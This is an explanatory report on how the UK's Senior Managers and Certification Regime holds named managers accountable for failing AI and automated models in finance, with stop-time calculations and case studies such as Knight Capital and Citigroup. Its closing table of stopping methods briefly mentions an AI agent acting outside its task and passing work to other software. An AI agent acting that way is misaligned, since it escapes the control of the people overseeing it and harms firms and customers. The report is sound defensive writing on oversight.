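# Senior managers' accountability for AI models that cannot be stopped in time

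## The UK rules that make a named manager answerable

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) is the set of UK rules under which individuals in financial firms answer to regulators for what happens in their part of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime, which started with banks in 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector. The regulators have declined to create a senior role responsible for AI, so a manager who answers for an activity also answers for any AI model that carries it out.

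Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to screen outgoing payments for fraud. The model scores each payment, and software holds any payment above a threshold until a member of staff has looked at it. Shortly after one in the morning, a supplier changes the format of a data feed. The model then receives blanks instead of payee details and gives those payments low scores, so the software releases them. Nobody notices until the day shift arrives at seven and finds the review queue almost empty. By then several thousand payments that should have been held have left the bank, some of them to fraudsters. It is not obvious who should answer for this, because the supplier's engineer did not know what the payee details were used for, the data scientist who built the model left last year, and the manager who approved its use was asleep at the time.

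The bank is answerable first, because it holds the authorisation to do business and owes the duties that come with it. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), the regulators can also take action against individuals, and several people at this bank could be held answerable.

### Where the regime came from and whom it covers

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which Parliament set up after the scandal over rigged interest-rate benchmarks, reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which added a new regime to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the main statute on financial regulation. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as a response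 to the serious problems that the financial crisis exposed. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers put much of the detail into statute because confidence in the oversight of finance was low at the time. The government now wants to remove that detail from statute.

The PRA is part of the Bank of England and supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and a few large investment firms, mainly to keep them safe and sound. The FCA supervises how firms of every kind treat customers and behave in markets, and it is the only supervisor for the many firms outside the PRA's remit. People in the industry call a bank "dual-regulated" and an asset manager or mortgage broker "solo-regulated". The regime has applied to insurers since December 2018 and to most solo-regulated firms since December 2019. It still does not cover exchanges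 and clearing houses. In 2023 Parliament passed provisions to include them, but the Treasury does not currently plan to bring those provisions into force.

National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) lists the regime's three parts. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval before they start. The firm itself must certify every year that the next layer of staff, whose work could cause significant harm, are fit and proper. Almost everyone in the firm must follow a short set of conduct rules. The senior roles have official names and numbers, so the chief executive, for instance, holds senior management function 1, or SMF1.

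### The duty of responsibility

Section 66 of FSMA lets either regulator act against a person who appears to it to be guilty of misconduct, provided it is also satisfied that action is appropriate in all the circumstances. Section 66A defines misconduct for the FCA and section 66B does so for the PRA. Each section contains three alternative conditions, labelled A, B and C. Lawyers and regulators call condition C the duty of responsibility, although the phrase appears in neither section. Under the heading *Conduct of approved persons and others*, the Act gives it four elements, and a regulator needs all of them:

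1. The person was a senior manager of the firm, meaning someone with a regulator's approval to perform a designated senior management function.
2. At that time the firm broke a "relevant requirement", or went on breaking one.
3. At that time the manager was responsible for managing any of the firm's activities to which the breach related.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in the same position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

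The second element is a breach of a relevant requirement. Several thousand bad payments are a loss, but not automatically a breach. A relevant requirement is one imposed by or under FSMA, which includes the regulators' own rulebooks, by a short list of other regulations, or by anything the Treasury adds by order. For the payment model, the obvious candidate is the FCA rule requiring a bank to keep adequate policies and procedures against financial crime. If the bank's controls were sound and one freak fault got past all of them, there may be no breach, and then no manager is liable under condition C. If the bank had never tested what the model did with missing data, the FCA has a much better case that the controls were inadequate. On that view, the breach began when the model went live, perhaps two years before the fault at one in the morning, and the manager had all that time to put it right.

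That matters because the fourth element covers both failing to prevent a breach and failing to stop one that is under way. With the manager asleep and no alarm set to wake anyone, little could be done to stop a breach during the six hours in question, so the case would depend on what the manager had arranged beforehand.

The regulator must prove its case to the civil standard, more likely than not. The amendment notes to section 66A, in *Misconduct* (2020), date this rule to 10 May 2016, when an amendment added the fourth element and removed subsection (6). Parliament abandoned the older scheme, which would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The four elements have not changed since 2016, and later amendments have only extended the rules from banks to every firm authorised under FSMA.

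Section 66B repeats the elements for the PRA but applies only to firms that the PRA authorises. Its list of relevant requirements also leaves out the regulations on investment funds in the FCA's version. At the bank in the example, both regulators could act, whichever one approved the manager.

Condition B applies to anyone "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm. It would matter if the manager had known the model could not handle blanks and left it running. It is of little use against someone who knew nothing, which is more common when an automated system fails at night.

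### The senior manager conduct rules

Under condition A a person commits misconduct by breaking the conduct rules that the regulators make under section 64A. The firm need not have broken anything. The FCA keeps its version of the rules in its Code of Conduct sourcebook, known as COCON, and the PRA has matching rules of its own. Four of them apply specifically to senior managers:

- **SC1, effective control.** Take reasonable steps to ensure that the business for which you are responsible is controlled effectively.
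- **SC2, compliance.** Take reasonable steps to ensure that this business complies with regulatory requirements and standards.
- **SC3, delegation.** Take reasonable steps to ensure that you delegate only to an appropriate person, and oversee effectively how that person carries out the task.
- **SC4, disclosure.** Disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice.

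SC1 applies most directly to the payment model. An empty review queue can mean that nothing needed review or that the screening system has stopped working, and a bank that cannot tell which until seven in the morning has a control weakness. The FCA could argue this even if every payment released that night had been genuine.

SC3 is harder to apply to a model because it concerns delegation to a person. On a plain reading, a manager who lets a model decide which payments to hold has delegated to whoever runs the model, perhaps a head of data science or an outside supplier, and must choose and oversee that person or firm properly. SC1 and SC2 then cover the manager's reliance on the model itself, which leaves no gap in accountability. A contract with a supplier is not enough to satisfy SC3, because the manager must still oversee the supplier's work.

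The FCA tightened its guidance on disclosure this year. Its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) gives as one example of a breach of SC2 a failure to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff, agents and contractors who become aware of a reportable matter pass it on, so that the FCA hears of it promptly. The duty holds even where the same facts also appear in legally privileged documents. The draft had called for reports "without delay", but the FCA dropped those words after firms objected. Even so, if an on-call contractor sees at 3 a.m. that a model's scores have collapsed, the senior manager should already have arranged for the contractor to report it.

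Managers must also follow the individual conduct rules that apply to nearly all staff, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence.

### What a regulator can do to the manager

Once a regulator has established misconduct, section 66 allows it to take one or more actions against the manager. It can impose a financial penalty of any amount it considers appropriate, or publish a statement of the misconduct. It can also suspend the manager's approval or attach conditions to it, each for up to two years, or limit how long the approval lasts. A suspension may cover only part of a role, and a condition may require or forbid a specified action. A manager who breaches a condition loses the approval from that moment, as if the regulator had withdrawn it.

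Section 56 of FSMA also allows the regulators to ban a person from working in regulated finance if the person is not fit and proper. A single lapse of oversight would not usually be enough to show this.

The procedure gives the manager some protection. The regulator must first send a warning notice stating the proposed penalty or the text of the proposed statement, then a decision notice, and the manager can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. For recent misconduct, the regulator has six years to start the procedure from the day it first knew of the misconduct or could reasonably have inferred it from information it had. A bank that reports its payment failure on the Monday may therefore start the six-year period for its own managers.

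### Statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps

Two documents bear on the third element of condition C, which is who was responsible for what. A statement of responsibilities sets out what one senior manager is responsible for. A firm supplies it to the regulator with each application for approval, under section 60 of FSMA, and has to revise it if the responsibilities change significantly. A responsibilities map shows who is responsible for what across the whole firm and who reports to whom.

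Every firm with senior managers needs statements, but a map is required only of banks, insurers and other dual-regulated firms, and of the largest solo-regulated firms, which the FCA classes as "enhanced". Firms in the two lower classes, "core" and "limited scope", do not need one. The FCA's new guidance on allocating responsibilities therefore includes looking after the map in its list for the larger firms but not in its list for core firms.

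Size largely determines whether a firm is classed as enhanced, and the thresholds rose on 10 July 2026. An asset manager now becomes enhanced at £65 billion of assets under management, up from £50 billion. The threshold for revenue from consumer lending rose from £100 million to £130 million a year, and the one for intermediaries such as brokers rose from £35 million to £45 million. All three are three-year averages, and there are other ways to qualify. Core firms, the tier below, have neither a chief risk function nor a chief operations function among their designated roles, so an asset manager with £60 billion and a great deal of automated trading may have no approved manager whose role by definition covers technology.

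The FCA says in its guidance that any responsibility a firm fails to allocate falls to the chief executive by default, so a firm should not leave one unassigned in the hope that nobody will be blamed. One purpose of the rules is to make firms allocate responsibilities expressly, so that none falls to the chief executive in this way.

Condition C depends on who was in fact responsible for managing the activity at the time of the breach, so neither document settles the legal question. A signed statement is strong evidence, and most managers would struggle to dispute one, but a regulator can still show that someone else was in charge.

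### One model, several managers

Return to the bank. Its screening model does not sit neatly in anyone's department, and the regulators could reasonably begin with four people.

The holder of the chief operations function (SMF24) has overall responsibility for a firm's internal operations and technology. That includes the broken data feed, the supplier relationship, the overnight monitoring and the means of switching the model off. The holder of the chief risk function (SMF4) has overall responsibility for risk controls, and would have to explain whether anybody independent of the builders had tested the model and what limits applied to it. The head of the business that uses the model, here payments, chose to rely on automated screening and probably had a say in the score threshold, since every held payment keeps a customer waiting. In a big enough bank this person holds SMF6, the head of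 key business area function. Elsewhere they may hold SMF18, a role for the senior person in charge of an area that no other function covers.

The fourth person holds the prescribed responsibility for financial crime. Prescribed responsibilities are duties that the regulators list and that a firm must assign to named senior managers. In April the FCA published tables showing which roles suit which responsibilities. At a bank, giving responsibility for financial crime to the head of a business area or to an SMF18 would generally be harder to justify. The tables don't classify the chief risk and chief operations functions either way, because the FCA says nothing about these roles makes them more or less suitable. Their suitability depends on whether the person is the most senior one managing the area. The bank that put its head of payments in charge of stopping payment fraud may therefore have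 to justify that choice, though the FCA accepts unusual allocations where the firm has a good reason.

The wording of condition C allows all four managers to be liable for one night's failure. It covers a manager responsible for "any of" the activities to which the breach related, and a failure of payment screening relates to technology, risk control, the payments business and financial crime. But each manager faces a separate test, because the Act compares each with a person in that manager's position. Nobody would expect the chief risk officer to have repaired the data feed, or the chief operations officer to have chosen the threshold.

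The same logic can work in the managers' favour. If operations believed the feed was in order and risk believed the model had passed its tests, each manager may have acted reasonably while the fault lay in a gap between their responsibilities. Regulators press firms to close such gaps in advance. Under the new FCA guidance, a firm should not normally split a prescribed responsibility. If it does, it should generally divide it between no more than two managers, and every part must belong clearly to one of them. A firm can follow this guidance and still overlook something a model depends on.

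Where a parent company builds and runs the model for the whole group, a group executive outside the UK bank who has significant influence over its regulated business may also need approval as a group entity senior manager (SMF7). The PRA made clear in April that it may identify such people itself, and that the bank should then apply for their approval without delay.

### What the April 2026 reforms changed

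The regulators announced a first phase of reforms on 22 April 2026, and most of it took effect two days later. Much of the phase concerns forms, references and criminal records checks. Besides the thresholds and guidance already described, two changes affect who is accountable for a failing model.

The rules on standing in for an absent senior manager have changed. A firm used to have 12 weeks to obtain approval for someone filling a temporary or unforeseen gap. It now has 12 weeks to submit the application, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides, which the law gives it three months to do. A stand-in could therefore run a bank's operations for nearly six months without approval. The four senior manager conduct rules now apply to stand-ins. Six of the eight respondents who commented on this to the PRA broadly supported it, though one thought it unreasonable to judge a stand-in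 like a permanent holder of the post. The PRA replied that it already takes account of how long a person has been in the role and how much time they had to act.

The duty of responsibility, however, does not seem to apply to the stand-in, because Parliament defined a senior manager for condition C as someone with approval, and the stand-in has none. If the payment model failed during those months, the FCA could proceed against the stand-in for poor control under SC1, but under condition C it would have to proceed against somebody else, quite possibly the chief executive.

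The other change gives firms up to six months to submit a revised statement or map, which they used to send in as changes occurred. If there have been several changes, they need submit only the latest version. The regulators first proposed that dual-regulated firms submit every version, but dropped the idea. Firms must still keep a full record. Some respondents warned the FCA that statements and maps might become inconsistent with each other. If a model passes from one team to another during a reorganisation, the regulator's copy could name the old owner for months, and an investigator would need the bank's own records to find out who owned it at the time of an incident.

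### What the second phase would change

The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in May 2026, and the FCA and PRA published their own proposals on 22 October to be ready for it. According to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), a law firm's summary written while the Bill was before Parliament, the consultation closes on 22 January 2027, final rules should follow in the first half of that year, and the changes would take effect about six months later. Until then, the provisions described above remain in force.

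The duty of responsibility would remain. Some senior managers would start work once the regulator had been notified, without waiting for its approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) names the chairs of the main board committees, the senior independent director and the head of internal audit in this group. None of them runs a model day to day. The Treasury has promised that these managers will face the same requirements as the others, and the regulators' proposals keep them under both the duty of responsibility and the conduct rules. Condition C currently depends on approval, so the Bill has to change that definition for the Treasury to keep its promise.

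The plan to abolish SMF18 matters more for AI. A bank that has given this role to a head of data or a head of payments would have to move the responsibility to another senior manager, most likely someone higher up, such as the chief operations officer. A&O Shearman notes that the FCA would also allow more delegation and layered management. Fewer managers would be named, and the one answerable for a model would often be a level further from the people who understand it. Some respondents to the Treasury had warned that cutting the number of roles too far could leave gaps in complex firms or overload the remaining managers.

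The annual certification of staff below senior managers would also end. These staff include the people who approve and monitor trading algorithms. They would still have to follow the conduct rules, and the PRA would keep an integrity check for the firms it supervises. But a senior manager could no longer point to a current certificate as a sign that they had delegated to an appropriate person, so more would depend on what the manager had done to check that the person was suitable.

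Statements and maps would become largely internal documents. The Treasury intends to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements and leave the matter to the regulators' rules. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the regulators propose that firms still keep both documents up to date but no longer submit revised versions. The regulators would also remove nine prescribed responsibilities and raise the threshold at which asset managers count as enhanced to £100 billion, so fewer would need a map.

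## How fast a harm grows and how long a stop takes

Whether anyone could have stopped a failing model in time depends on two durations. The harm window runs from the start of a fault until the loss passes the firm's limit. The stop time runs from the start of the fault until its effects cease. If the stop time is longer than the harm window, the firm will exceed its limit even if the responsible manager acts as soon as they are alerted.

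### The stop-time sum

Stop time is the sum of five stages:

- Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a person or an automatic check notices that something is wrong.
- Escalation lasts until the news reaches somebody with the authority to act.
- Decision lasts until that person orders a stop, and includes any time spent checking whether the alarm is genuine.
- Execution lasts until the model has ceased to act.
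- Clearing lasts until the firm has completed, cancelled or reversed whatever the model had already set going.

Stop time is measured from when the fault occurs, so a firm that switches a model off ten minutes after an alarm may still have a stop time of many hours. At the bank whose supplier changed a data feed at one in the morning, detection alone took six hours, and a better off switch would not have shortened it. Detection, decision and execution need not all involve people, since a limit built into the software can complete all three within a fraction of a second.

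Suppose the harm grows at a steady rate r, in pounds per hour. After t hours the loss is r × t, which reaches the limit L when t equals L/r. The harm window is therefore L/r, and a stop works only if

stop time ≤ L / r

The same condition can be written as r × stop time ≤ L, which shows more clearly that a firm can meet it by slowing the harm as well as by stopping the model faster. Raising L would also satisfy the inequality, but it would not reduce the firm's losses.

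The formula assumes that harm continues at the full rate until clearing ends. Harm often declines once the model is switched off, so the formula can overstate the loss. The formula also assumes that the harm is made up of many small errors. Where a single action can cause a loss greater than L, there is no window, and only a check before the action will help.

### A payment-screening model that gets slightly worse

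In this invented example, a bank's payment-screening model makes 2,000 decisions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, either releasing a fraudulent payment or holding a genuine one. A fault raises the error rate to 4%, which adds 40 errors an hour. At an average of £150 each, these cost the bank £6,000 an hour. The bank has set a limit of £100,000, which the extra errors would reach in 100,000 / 6,000, or about 16.7 hours. This is the harm window.

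The bank takes 14 hours to detect the fault, 2 to escalate it, 3 to decide and 1 to switch the model off. Clearing adds no time, because the model finishes processing each payment as it arrives. The stop time is therefore 20 hours, and the loss is £120,000.

The fourteen-hour wait is understandable because the model was already making 40 errors an hour when it worked normally, at a cost of £6,000 an hour. Staff have to notice that this loss has doubled, even though each new error looks like the ones they see every day. If they check only a sample of decisions, the wait may be longer.

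The bank has several ways to reduce the loss:

| Change | Extra loss per hour | Stop time | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £6,000 | 20 hours | £120,000 |
| An engineer on call may stop the model without asking, which removes the 3-hour decision | £6,000 | 17 hours | £102,000 |
| Detection takes 7 hours instead of 14 | £6,000 | 13 hours | £78,000 |
| A permanent cap of 1,500 decisions an hour | £4,500 | 20 hours | £90,000 |
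| The same cap, imposed only once staff detect the fault | £6,000, then £4,500 | 20 hours | £111,000 |

Removing the decision stage still leaves the bank £2,000 over its limit, because detection takes most of the time. The permanent cap brings the loss under the limit without a faster stop. It cuts the extra errors from 40 an hour to 30, which lengthens the harm window to about 22 hours. But the cap has to be in force before the fault begins, so at busy times up to 500 payments an hour must wait or go to staff, even on days when nothing is wrong. The calculation assumes that those staff make no more mistakes than the model did when it was working properly.

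A bank has to choose what size of fault to plan for. If the error rate had jumped to 10%, the extra loss would have been £24,000 an hour and the window a little over four hours, though staff would probably have noticed a fault that size much sooner. A rise from 2% to 2.5% costs £1,500 an hour and gives a window of almost three days, but staff may not notice it for a month. The worst case for the bank can therefore be a moderate fault, or even a small one that goes unnoticed for long enough.

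### When harm compounds

Some harms lead to more of the same harm. Fraudsters who find that a bank is letting their payments through may tell others. Automated selling can push down a price and trigger more automated selling. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions through other software with little step-by-step approval, may start tasks that start more tasks.

If a loss begins at H and doubles every d minutes, it reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t minutes, and the harm window for a limit L is now d × log₂(L/H). For example, an invented loss of £1,000 that doubles every ten minutes passes a limit of £1 million after about 100 minutes, because growing a thousandfold takes almost exactly ten doublings. Stopping at 90 minutes instead would halve the loss to about £512,000, and stopping at 80 minutes would halve it again, while each ten minutes of delay beyond 100 would double it.

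This makes early readings misleading. After 20 minutes the loss is £4,000, having grown by an average of £150 a minute. Someone who assumed that pace would continue would expect the loss to take more than four days to reach £1 million, but it takes only another 80 minutes. After 50 minutes, halfway through the window, the loss is still only £32,000.

Compounding also shortens the warning that an alarm gives. If a harm accumulates at a constant rate and reaches the limit in 100 minutes, an alarm set at 10% of the limit goes off after 10 minutes and leaves 90 in which to act. With the compounding loss, the same alarm goes off after about 66 minutes and leaves 33. Raising the limit tenfold, to £10 million, adds only another 33 minutes.

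Harm cannot compound forever, because fraudsters run out of accounts to empty and an agent runs out of budget or computing capacity. A firm can set such limits deliberately, and a limit on the number of actions may protect it from compounding harm better than responding a few minutes faster.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two share-trading cases provide real times for the calculation, though neither involved an AI model. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost money because of obsolete code on a server, and Citigroup's London trading firm lost money after a trader typed a number into the wrong box.

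Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to Knight's order router, software that split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If activated, Power Peg would now send child orders without stopping.

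In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers so that it could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg, so the flag would start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The first sign came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Orders for pre-market trading passed through the router, and an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The firm had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money, about twice as long as the incident lasted.

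At 9:30 the eighth server began to process customers' orders. Senior staff saw almost at once that something was wrong, because a large position was building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. They could not quickly tell where the position came from, because the account held positions from several sources. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a failing system from the market. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading.

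In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because orders carrying the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. A stop would have been safe whatever the cause, but this repair relied on a wrong diagnosis.

The orders stopped about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

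The harm to Knight continued after the router was stopped, because Knight now held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight built the positions in 45 minutes and cleared them afterwards, so the common description of the loss as having happened in 45 minutes is not strictly accurate. Spread over those 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute.

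Knight had a $2 million limit on the account's gross position but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The pace varied, but no plausible variation would have left time for a telephone call. Senior staff were watching a screen that required them to know the limits themselves and that lagged when volumes were high. Yet Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which worked when losses exceeded a limit.

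Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup Global Markets, 2 May 2022

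The second case began with a trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. It was a bank holiday, and the tool some traders used to build such baskets of shares was unavailable. The trader entered the order by hand and put 58 million in the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup Global Markets Limited gives the times:

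| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave. |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides all those that the system allows a trader to override. |
| 08:56:40 | A trading algorithm starts to sell. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders reach the monitoring screen. |
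| 09:07 | The trader looks at a risk system and sees a position of the wrong sign, growing rapidly. |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order, after several attempts. |
| 09:31 | A separate control team emails the monitoring desk about the orders. |
| About 13:30 | That team, having had no reply, follows up. |

A missing data feed helped to hide the mistake. Without a price for the index, the software multiplied the quantity by minus one, so the only field the trader checked for the basket's size showed minus 58 million, close enough to what the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the true size of the remaining basket, about $196 billion.

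The firm's automatic controls included blocks that no trader could override, which stopped $248 billion of the basket. A further $7 billion failed to enter the algorithm because of missing data and closed markets. Once selling began, other controls suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders, leaving 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, free to trade until the trader stepped in. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

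The trader cancelled the order 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the first sale. Detection took more than ten of those minutes, and cancelling the order took most of the rest. Escalation and decision took almost no time, because the trader who noticed the error had also placed the order and could cancel it. Detection was partly luck. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the same events says the trader had opened the risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked something correctly.

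The people whose job was to watch for such errors did not stop this one. The desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate the 284 alerts. When European markets fell, the desk called around the firm and read the newswires to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall to an order from its own firm. The control team's email arrived 20 minutes late, and nobody answered it. It also understated the problem, because the team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. If the firm had depended on that email, detection and escalation alone would have taken over 34 minutes. At the average pace of selling, the firm would have sold about $3.5 billion of shares by then.

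The loss would have been larger if the algorithm had not been built to spread its sales over the rest of the day. Before the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. The designers wanted to avoid moving prices, but spreading the sales also reduced r, as the volume cap did in the payments example, and gave a slow human response some chance of working.

There was much less time to prevent harm to other investors. The main index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. The regulators say only that this fall "coincided" with the orders. If the orders caused it, most of the harm to the market occurred before the trader noticed anything.

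The FCA put most weight on a missing control that would have acted before the first sale. The London desk had no block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the London firm had also raised the threshold for suspending trading in a stock from a 5% price move to 15%, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, in each case after a 30% discount for settling.

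The PRA also describes an earlier incident at the same firm. In May 2021 an algorithm began to send repeated orders in a single stock at about 600 a second. The exchange discovered this at 14:27. Citigroup's technology team sought approval from a trading desk and then cancelled the parent order. By 14:45 the orders had stopped, but the algorithm had sent 1,066,493 of them. If the rate was constant, the orders began at about 14:15, so detection took about 12 minutes, the remaining stages took about 18, and roughly 60% of the orders went out after the exchange had found the problem. The firm's own monitoring missed the problem because a software bug had switched off the control that should have raised the alarm.

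### What carries over to AI models

The stop-time sum applies to any system that acts repeatedly without waiting for approval, however it reaches its decisions. An AI model that sends orders through the same routers could do damage at the same speed. Knight's failed repair is probably more relevant to an AI model than to ordinary software. With enough time, Knight's engineers could have found the fault in the code, but a machine-learning model may have no faulty line, only a pattern of scores that no longer fits the data. A firm that insists on a diagnosis first may therefore take a very long time to stop such a model.

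The two trading cases are a poorer guide to how long a subtle fault would take to find, because both errors were obvious. A count of orders entering and leaving Knight's router would have exposed the fault, and an instruction to sell $444 billion at Citigroup was clearly a mistake. A rise in the payment model's error rate from 2% to 4% would be harder to notice. The trading cases still suggest that people can fail to stop even an obvious fault within minutes.

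### Slower harms are often harder to see

Few financial activities move as fast as share trading, but in the slower ones the harm may take much longer to become visible. The table gives rough orders of magnitude:

| Activity | How fast harm builds | When it becomes visible | What remains after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Seconds to minutes | Almost at once, in positions and prices | Positions to unwind |
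| Payments | Minutes to hours | Hours or days if customers complain, years if nobody has reason to | Money to trace and checks to redo |
| Insurance pricing | Weeks to months, as policies renew | Months or longer | Refunds to customers |
| Credit | Days to months, as the lender approves loans | Months, when borrowers miss payments | Loans with years to run |

Customers who lose money to a fraudster usually complain, which gives the bank a late but fairly reliable warning. A bank gets no such warning when it fails to check a payment for money laundering, because no customer complains about that. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank describes an automated monitoring system that the bank switched on in June 2016. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the system rejected the records of those payments, and of later ones too, until the account record was updated.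 Metro found the fault in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system. By then it had affected about 166,000 accounts, and the bank had failed to monitor more than 46.5 million transactions worth over £31.5 billion.

Metro took two years and ten months to detect the fault and another three months to repair it temporarily. Clearing meant reviewing the missed transactions, which the bank finished only in 2022. Escalation also failed. The FCA noted when it announced the fine that junior staff had raised concerns in 2017 and 2018 that some transactions were going unmonitored, but their warnings did not lead the bank to the fault.

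A similar absence of alerts hid a fault at Starling Bank, which screens customers against the official list of people under financial sanctions. *Enforcement Watch*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, reports that because of a wrong setting dating from July 2017, the system checked customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. Starling found the error in January 2023, when a review showed that automated screening had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers in seven months. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling says that the bank acted immediately once it knew, but the fault had already gone undetected for five and a half years, so the speed of the response made little difference.

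Most home and motor insurance policies last a year, so if renewals are evenly spread, a pricing fault reaches about a twelfth of customers each month, which limits how fast the harm grows. But customers who pay too much can't tell from their bill, because it doesn't show what others were offered. Direct Line, a large British insurer, charged some renewing customers more than it would have charged them as new customers, which the FCA had banned. The Independent's *Direct Line to pay out £30m* quotes the company as blaming an error in how it had implemented the rules, which had come in the year before. Direct Line had to search its past policies for everyone affected. Insurance Business' *Direct Line facing £30 million redress bill* reports that the company had already set aside half of the estimated £30 million in its 2022 accounts.

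Credit has the longest delay between the error and the evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lending model approves 500 loans a day, and because of a fault 1% of them are bad loans it would previously have refused. If each bad loan costs the lender £2,000, the fault adds £10,000 of eventual losses a day. With a limit of £500,000, the harm window is 50 days. If it takes 90 days of missed payments to show that the loans are bad, the lender has committed itself to £900,000 of losses before the first clear evidence arrives. Switching the model off at that point prevents further bad loans but does nothing about those already made.

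The opposite error, refusing people who would have repaid, may never show up in repayment figures, because those applicants never received a loan. Responding faster to losses would not help the lender in either case. The lender would have to watch something that changes sooner, such as the share of applicants the model approves or the data going into the model.

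## What it takes to stop a running model

A lender that sees its loan approvals jump still needs a way to respond. It could block the largest loans, switch the model off or go back to last month's version. The quickest methods act within milliseconds but leave the model running. The table lists six methods, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Method | What triggers it | Who or what decides | What keeps running |
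|---|---|---|---|
| Limit checked before each action | A proposed action breaks a set rule, such as a maximum value | Software | The model, which moves on to its next action |
| Automatic halt | A running total, such as losses or the number of actions, passes a threshold | Software, often with a person needed to restart | Actions already sent, and the systems that feed the model |
| Kill functionality | An alarm, or a person's suspicion | An authorised person, or software | Completed actions and their consequences |
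| Switch to a fallback | A judgement that the model is unfit to use but the service has to continue | The person in charge of the service, or software | The service, using a simpler model, fixed rules or staff |
| Restore an earlier version | Evidence that a recent change caused the fault | Engineers, usually with someone's approval | The service, using the old version |
| Withdraw an AI agent's access | Signs that the agent is acting outside its task | Whoever controls its passwords and keys | The agent itself, and any task it has passed to other software |

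A limit checked before each action works even if nobody knows anything is wrong. At the bank whose payment-screening model received blanks instead of payee details, a rule against releasing any payment scored on missing data would have held the payments from the first minute. But the rule has to test for the right thing, and a cap on payment size would not have helped that night if all the payments were of ordinary size. Limits also fail when a firm sets them too high or lets staff click past them, as the trader at Citigroup did.

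Automatic halts can catch harm that builds up from many small actions. Suppose the screening model normally holds about 100 payments an hour overnight, and the bank programs it to stop releasing payments if it holds fewer than 50 in an hour. Once the blanks arrived, the number would have dropped towards zero, and the software would have halted the model at about two in the morning, five hours before the day shift came in. The same halt might miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, because if the model releases more fraudulent payments and also holds more genuine ones, the total it holds may not change.

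A more sensitive threshold produces more false alarms. A halt that misfires in one hour in every thousand will interrupt a round-the-clock service about nine times a year, and after a few interruptions staff will be tempted to loosen the threshold. Regulators still favour automation where harm spreads quickly. In a joint statement on cyber attacks in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury encouraged firms to consider automated defences that can match the speed of attacks using AI.

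Kill functionality stops everything a system is doing, whatever caused the problem. Usually a person has to decide to use it, so stopping the system takes at least as long as escalating the problem and making that decision. It fails if nobody on duty has the authority to use it, or if the person with that authority waits for a diagnosis. Large firms often run copies of one model on several servers to share the work, and a stop that misses one copy may allow considerable harm to continue.

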